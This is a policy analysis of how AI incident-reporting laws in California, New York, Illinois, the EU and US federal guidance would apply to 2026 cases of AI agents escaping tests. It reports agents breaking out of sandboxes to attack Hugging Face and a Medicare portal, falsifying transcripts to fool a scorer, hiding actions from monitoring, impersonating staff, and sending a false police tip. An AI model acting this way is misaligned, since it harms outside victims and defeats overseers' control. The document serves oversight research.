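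The remedy depends on whether the test or the model was at fault. If it was the test, the company should repair the tasks and the network, and can keep using the model elsewhere. If it was the model, it may misbehave wherever it has powerful tools, so the company has to retrain or withdraw it and check any models derived from it. A regulator that blamed the test would write rules about containment, while one that blamed the model would write rules about training and release. OpenAI acted on both explanations. It blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.

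Companies have reason to prefer the explanation that costs them less, and for a company that sells models this will often be that the test was faulty. The terms of the outside inquiry also favoured this explanation. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI asked them to add the question of whether the test had contributed to the behaviour, while the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. They could therefore confirm that the test was at fault but could not say how much of the fault lay in training.

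Comparing different models in the same test can help separate the effect of the model from that of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from the main message board, or about 10 per cent, but made up only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The main research model accounted for nearly all the rest. On these rough figures, a Sol agent on the board was about half as likely to join the attack as an agent running the main research model, even though both models faced the same kind of tasks and could use the same server. This suggests that the model mattered as well as the test, but the difference could have other causes, such as Sol agents having smaller budgets or joining at quieter times.

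A better experiment would run both models in the original test and in a repaired version. If agents escaped only when a very persistent model was given an impossible task, changing either the model or the task would have prevented the attack, and it would be pointless to argue over which was the real cause. However, repairing the test would prevent escapes only in that test, while a better-behaved model would be safer everywhere.

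According to OpenAI's timeline, the company trained its research model during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the package server. The model may therefore have learned a habit from the network fault and repeated it in the July tests. Repairing the server would not remove such a habit, and a new model trained on an equally faulty server could learn it again.

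## What current AI reporting laws would have caught

In 2026, the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems mostly disclosed it without a law clearly requiring it. Two articles of the EU's AI Act and three American state laws come closest to requiring such disclosure. Their wording can be tested against four cases: the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent's entry into the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme (Medicare), Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Claude's 20 visa applications.

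| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | December 2027 at the earliest |
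| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
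| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | A state agency | January 2027 |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer has to report but faces no fine if it doesn't. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million in California for the same failure.

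### The four kinds of event in SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it covers models that have not yet been released. But its definition of a critical safety incident lists only four kinds of event. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they exclude the same events.

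| Kind of event | Condition that narrows it |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury must result |
| A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury must result |
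| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | It must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

None of the four cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights or caused anything like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The loss-of-control clause requires "death or bodily injury", so it excludes the Hugging Face case, even though about 700 agents attacked another company without their developer's knowledge. Yet a developer would have to report a single agent that escaped control and broke a technician's wrist with a robot arm.

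The deception clause does not require an injury, but it covers only deception of the developer. Claude's tip about an unsolved homicide could have misled the police, and the false visa forms could have misled the State Department, but neither was aimed at Anthropic. Coverage of the Medicare case would depend on whether the agent hid its activity from OpenAI, because entering a government website does not in itself deceive the developer.

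The police tip may also fall outside SB 53 because Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent it, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. If Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law encourages a report but does not require one, whatever harm the model does.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to meeting the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena applied the clause in July 2026 and found every part of it uncertain. The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. The wording supports their reading, because the exclusion covers a test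 designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

They thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. Their conduct lacked a foreseeable route to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cautious lawyer could advise a company that the condition was met or that it wasn't.

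Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). He spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Those reports make deception much easier to argue, because they describe agents that disguised a malicious code change and falsified parts of their transcripts to fool a scorer. They do not settle the question of catastrophic risk, so Snow may still be right.

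The sequence shows why the clause is hard to apply. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but may need longer to find out whether its agents deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's stated approach as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, which strengthens the objection. A threshold that excludes the year's best documented control incident produces little of that evidence.

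Even a required report could contain little detail. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met these requirements in a few sentences without mentioning that its staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reveal a weak sandbox before anything escapes from it, but a company that had not recognised the danger would have no assessment of it to summarise.

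The public will see little of the incident reports and risk summaries, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents reported to it, according to LAist. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If no incident meets the threshold, the report will be empty, which readers might mistake for a sign of safety.

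Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps officials examine visa applications. A model that files visa applications is not in that category. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 would not have caught any of the four cases.

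Its design is still useful for comparison. The reporting period starts when a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

Article 55 is the relevant duty for Hugging Face. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Commission's template as described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

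"Without undue delay" is vague, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes it more precise. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, as Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, notes. Its deadlines run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
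- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

The company must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it met the five-day deadline, if that deadline applied.

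#### Is a break-in a "serious incident"?

The Code of Practice lists cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the Act's definition does not. It covers only events that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Hugging Face attack arguably led to none of these. Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the paper notes that the guidance isn't binding.

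Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A break-in that exposes personal data could plausibly meet the definition, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. An agent that steals only source code, or takes over a server and leaves, might not cause any of the listed harms. A company that has signed the code would have promised to report such a breach within five days if it was serious, but a company that hasn't signed could argue that the law doesn't require a report.

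OpenAI has also filed an incident report about its agents' use of the German programmers' wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This case fits the definition less well, because vandalism of a hobby site is hard to describe as serious harm to property. Either OpenAI chose to report more than it had to, or it expected the Commission to read the definition broadly. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI avoided undue delay. He did say that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans.

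#### Is a model under test covered?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) raises the same doubt based on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and a "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market. If OpenAI never meant to release its research model, it may not legally have been that model's provider.

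The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test. The exception fits this case awkwardly, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data, and OpenAI had planned a contained test. The exception would more naturally cover a developer that deliberately sent an agent to work on live websites.

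Others think the Act can reach unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. One of the Act's recitals exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, which implies that some internal use is covered. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of their models, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

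The argument may also depend on which of the two models it is applied to. Arnold and Llerena describe GPT-5.6 Sol separately from the "unreleased" model in the attack. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, later tests of it were not pre-release tests. But Sol made up only about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, so a duty limited to Sol would cover a small part of the attack.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico has offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules while a model is being tested, but the Act applies if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. This would let the Commission demand reports of such escapes, but not of near misses inside a company or of escapes that harm only people outside the EU. It also seems to make the duty to prevent an accident enforceable only after the accident has happened. The Commission may try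 to avoid that result. People who spoke to Bloomberg said it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

No court has ruled on this. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55, but the exemption's wording gives the companies a serious defence.

### Requests for information, then perhaps an investigation

Legally, the European Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on 14 October 2026 that the EU was "investigating" them. Fischer and Presta also write that the AI Office opened an investigation. In December, the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

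A request for information is still a serious step. According to Mondaq, the AI Office uses it before formal proceedings to check whether a company complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring it or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

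The Commission sent requests more than once, which makes the dates confusing. The first went out on 29 August, four weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described requests on the same subjects in Dublin in October. Euronews connected those requests with the summer's incidents and said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

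The Commission may have sent its specific questions about the incidents later. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, quotes Virkkunen as saying that the questions went out the previous Friday, but Bloomberg's sources date them to October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

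Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The EU could not say how many incidents there had been, even though it had a reporting duty, companies that filed reports under it and a regulator with the power to ask for more.

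### The US federal government

No federal law specifically requires an AI company to report dangerous behaviour by its models. A Reuters explainer published by CNA in September 2026 describes the general laws that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about its safety. An agent that escapes a test without exposing personal data or affecting investors may trigger none of these laws.

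Criminal law is no easier to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately broken into Hugging Face in the same way, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Fischer and Presta note that this law requires proof of intentional access. OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a defendant with intentions of its own.

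On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance that introduced the term "control incident" and goes much further than any of these laws. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review groups them into five stages, and each stage addresses a failure in the 2026 cases.

| Stage | Practices | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and procedures | OpenAI's test agents shared a package server that was connected to the internet |
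| Detect | Monitor agents at every layer; test and protect the monitors | Some agents altered their own transcripts |
| Respond | Preserve evidence; contain and shut down the activity | Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July, and agents got out within about a day |
| Report | Notify affected parties; notify the government; share lessons publicly | OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |

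Some of the recommendations are stricter than current practice. The agencies want companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. Investigators should have people verify the main facts and should use models from a different family than the one that caused the incident, whereas Anthropic relied on Claude to review Claude's transcripts. Before restarting, a company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

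The guidance also suggests notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Companies should first meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to two federal centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has demanded that companies notify affected parties, but no statute backs the demand. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of controls and audits. Like the guidance, the accord is voluntary.

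Members of Congress have proposed bills, but Congress has not passed a reporting law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). CNA describes another bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they had taken reasonable precautions. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required a company to report an agent's escape.

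### Australia and the Medicare portal

The Medicare case shows the risk of relying on a developer's goodwill to notify victims. Fischer and Presta recount that, after discovering its agent had breached the statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

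Australia's general data-breach law, in force since 2018, requires the organisation that holds the data to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. The company whose agent broke in has no equivalent duty. A breach of a statistics portal may not qualify if the data doesn't identify anyone. American breach laws also mainly address the organisation that suffers the breach. That organisation is often the wrong one to rely on when an AI agent breaks in, because the developer may have the only records that show what happened.

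### Four cases against the thresholds

Published legal analysis mostly covers the Hugging Face case. The conclusions about the other cases below come from applying the laws' wording to the known facts, as if the New York and Illinois laws had already been in force. Article 73 would have caught none of the cases.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
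|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to California; arguable under the deception clause | Disputed; OpenAI reported it | Control incident |
| Medicare portal | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | Probably not, since the effect was in Australia | Probably a control incident |
| False police tip | No | No serious harm, and no effect in the EU | Control incident if "significant" |
| Visa applications | No | No serious harm, and no effect in the EU | Control incident if "significant" |

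The state laws and the EU's rules miss incidents for different reasons. California's law covers unreleased models, but only when there is an injury, a catastrophe or a particular kind of deception. The EU's rules cover a wider range of harm but may not apply to a model under test. A law that combined California's threshold with the EU's exemption would miss almost everything. The federal guidance covers more because its test is whether an agent broke its limits, and it lists "unauthorized communications with external parties" as an example. That description fits both the tip and the visa forms, if they were "significant".

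The laws' deadlines would have mattered more in some cases than in others. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials on the day it found them, faster than any of these laws requires. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed every deadline. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which is within California's 15 days but well beyond 72 hours. If Anthropic found the visa applications at the end of September, it took at least eight days to tell the State Department about them.

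Those comparisons make the laws look slightly better than they are, because the companies were notifying victims, while SB 53 sends ordinary reports to the Office of Emergency Services and not to the owner of the system an agent entered. Even if the false tip had met the threshold, Anthropic could have reported it to the office on time without ever telling the police in Philadelphia.

All four cases are public because somebody disclosed them, so the comparison tests the laws only on disclosed incidents. It also gives little evidence of what companies would do under a broader duty to report. OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to Brussels although it could have argued that the law did not require a report. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked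 for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. A broader duty might have changed Google's conduct more than OpenAI's.

Mandatory reporting could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment finds, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one. Laseter, the business scholar quoted by Darden, worries that regulation could unintentionally discourage voluntary reports. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts without being legally required to. A company might search fewer if it expected every discovery to start a 72-hour deadline, with a fine for missing it.

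## How findings become oversight rules

The case for building AI oversight on incidents rests on four premises: incidents reveal failures that tests missed; the causes of those failures recur, so a lesson from one case applies to others; reports reach somebody who can act on them; and the resulting changes make later accidents less likely.

Incident reporting prevents a serious failure only if every step in the process succeeds, so the least reliable step limits the result. Suppose 90 per cent of serious failures show up first in a smaller incident, 90 per cent of those have causes that recur, and 90 per cent of those lead to a report and a change, but only 30 per cent of the changes work. The process then prevents about 22 per cent of serious failures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3). Perfect reporting would raise this only to 24 per cent, while doubling the share of changes that work would raise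 it to 44 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a reporting law needs a way to check whether the changes worked.

### Four objections

Incidents reveal failures that tests miss. IT Brief New Zealand describes how an OpenAI model worked around a security scanner and told its user it had done so. OpenAI then redesigned its monitoring to follow the direction of a whole session instead of judging single actions. OpenAI also found that models retained instructions less reliably in long runs, which a short test would not have shown.

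The first severe failure could be irreversible. If an AI system copied itself to computers that its developer could not reach, people might never get the chance to write a better rule. Disasters tend to have precursors, as Three Mile Island had at Davis-Besse. AI disasters may have them too, but nobody can count on that, so some rules have to rest on forecasts. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations that would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The argument for a cap rests mostly on forecasts of what such systems might do. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but this power helps only if the system can still be shut down.

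Rules written after an accident may prevent only a repeat of that accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached it through the service that looks up internet addresses. A rule about package servers would not have prevented the September incident, but both would have been covered by a rule that no service inside a sandbox may carry an agent's requests to the internet. A good rule addresses the cause that several incidents share, which usually takes more than one report to find.

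Such causes also recur across companies. In October the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, as Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they recognised it and twice returned to the live site. An impossible task and a route to the internet had also contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and the outside investigators' report on it had been public since August.

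Companies may report less if a report can hurt them in court. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that anyone suing a company can use its written records of harm as evidence. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared record, but this has mostly not happened. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That could make one company's products safer, but other developers and the regulator would learn nothing from the incidents. A legal duty to report would not by itself make a company write its incidents down.

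AI also changes faster than law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, dates largely from December 2023. By August 2026 OpenAI considered it obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If a developer's own rules lasted less than three years, a statute written around particular capabilities is unlikely to last longer. Lawmakers can put lasting duties, such as reporting and preserving evidence, in the statute and leave technical details to guidance that an agency can revise. NIST, for example, plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part of the update would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems and a possible second part would cover misuse,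 malfunctions and unintended actions.

### Which events to report

The research organisation GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU. GovAI wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory reporting. The Forum says a broad duty to report could bury the important reports, and companies would interpret a vague duty differently. Companies might also tell each other less if sharing a problem with a competitor meant having to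 report it to a regulator.

Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack support GovAI's position. On 5 July OpenAI knew that somebody had taken over a shared server, but a law that required reports only after harm would not have covered this. The Forum's concern about volume is also justified. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents escalated six or seven cases a day, and the American nuclear regulator cut back its reporting rules because they produced too many reports of trivial events. A compromise would require prompt reports of a few specified events, such as an agent reaching a machine outside its sandbox or altering its own logs, and quarterly totals for the rest. Staff could apply such a list without guessing what harm might have followed, and the Forum asks for concrete thresholds.

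GovAI also wants the rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the known control incidents of 2026 happened. But companies would then have to describe unreleased models, which are among their most valuable secrets. A regulator that received such reports would become a target for spies and would need security strong enough to keep them out.

Even this extension would miss agents that no frontier developer runs. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and the worm could change its strategy as it spread. The company that released such a model would have no logs of what it did on a stranger's computer. Matias and Zhang therefore call for incident reporting that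 does not depend on the developer. In the preparation practices of their October guidance, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies open channels for reports from affected outsiders. A regulator would need such a channel too, for victims who cannot tell whose agent affected them.

### Tracing an agent and keeping the evidence

GovAI recommends more reliable ways to establish who was running an agent. Hugging Face did not know for a week whose agents had attacked it, and the German wiki's operators waited much longer to find out. Labels on test traffic would help little, since an escaped agent's traffic may not be labeled.

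Credentials can also mislead investigators. In a UK AI Security Institute test that OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, so a victim who traced the token would have blamed the wrong company. The founder of a security company, writing in TechRadar, recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential and treating the logs of the system it acts on as the independent evidence. This would help with agents a business has chosen to let in. For intruders, requiring developers to search their own records when a victim asks would probably be more useful. OpenAI's search of its records has already led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

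Such searches work only if the records still exist, and GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must keep. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and that the company discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September. Keeping test logs for a year would have covered the 54 days before discovery and the longer delays at Anthropic.

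Storage costs money, and old logs can contain personal data or working attack methods. Keeping a model is even riskier, because somebody could steal it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal guidance calls for companies to preserve models and their environments only to the extent an investigation needs. The company under investigation should not decide what the investigation needs, since nobody could rerun the Hugging Face attack, partly because OpenAI had shut down its main model.

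### A no-blame investigator or a regulator that can punish

GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU rules do not require them, even for incidents that companies must report. CSET has proposed an independent agency to conduct such investigations. Designing a requirement involves deciding who runs the investigation and what the investigator may do to the people it questions.

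| Body | Powers | Why a company would cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-blame investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board | Demands evidence and makes recommendations, but cannot fine anyone | Its findings carry no penalty | Others can ignore its recommendations |
| Regulator with penalties, such as the European Commission | Demands information, imposes fines and can restrict a model | The law compels it | Staff have reason to say as little as the law allows |
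| Evaluator that the company invites, such as METR or Redwood Research | Sees what the company agrees to show | The company chose it and helped set the terms | The company can narrow the scope and remove material |

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning blame, and a separate agency regulates the industry. Courts may not admit the Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so victims have to build their own case. This reduces the legal risk of being candid with investigators without abolishing liability.

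So far, AI incidents are attracting more prosecutors than no-blame investigators. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. He said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would never volunteer. But other companies would most need to know why letting the test continue on 27 June seemed reasonable, and an engineer who expects Bonta's office to read the interview will probably consult a lawyer before explaining that.

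An AI investigation board would also need experts, most of whom work for the companies it would investigate or for groups that depend on those companies' cooperation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem for safety assessments before release. It argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. California has chosen private assessors. Governor Newsom recently signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other setting up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

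### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is legal protection from some penalties for those who report promptly and candidly. GovAI suggests piloting one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The Institute for Security and Technology instead wants liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop for a developer's other duties.

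A simple calculation shows why both protection and penalties matter. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $2 million in fines and lawsuits, and if the company stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance of being caught. On money alone, silence is cheaper unless getting caught would cost more than $20 million. A safe harbour reduces the cost of reporting, outside audits raise the chance of discovery, and penalties for concealment raise the cost of getting caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small to change this company's decision.

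The main risk of a safe harbour is that it could also protect the company from victims' claims. It could also reward a company that reports its failures faithfully but never fixes them. A narrower version would bar the regulator from using a voluntary report against the company that sent it, much as American aviation rules do for pilots. Victims could still sue, and the protection would not apply to severe harm. A company that omitted an important fact, as Cruise did, would lose the protection.

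No AI regulator has shown that this works. The difficulty, as Hoefer describes it, is that a candid report contains the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor wants: what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Outside auditors could measure the effect of a pilot by sampling each company's transcripts before and during it and checking what share of incidents the company had reported.

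### Checking that the repair works

GovAI's final recommendation is that developers should plan how to fix their failures, that someone should check whether they have done so, and that the lessons should be shared with the whole industry. Ortega proposes a power to order changes at every relevant developer. This would spread fixes quickly, but it would spread bad fixes as quickly as good ones, and companies with different networks may need different fixes.

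A weaker power might be enough at first. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to answer in writing and must give its reasons if it refuses. An AI developer could face the same duty, which would have required OpenAI, for example, to explain publicly why it left the package server connected to both the agents and the internet after the repair of 6 July.

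Someone also has to test whether the fixes work. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

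### Who sees the reports

Technical detail that helps other developers can also help attackers, so the Frontier Model Forum's approach is to share it privately. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 covering information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats of unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security purposes.

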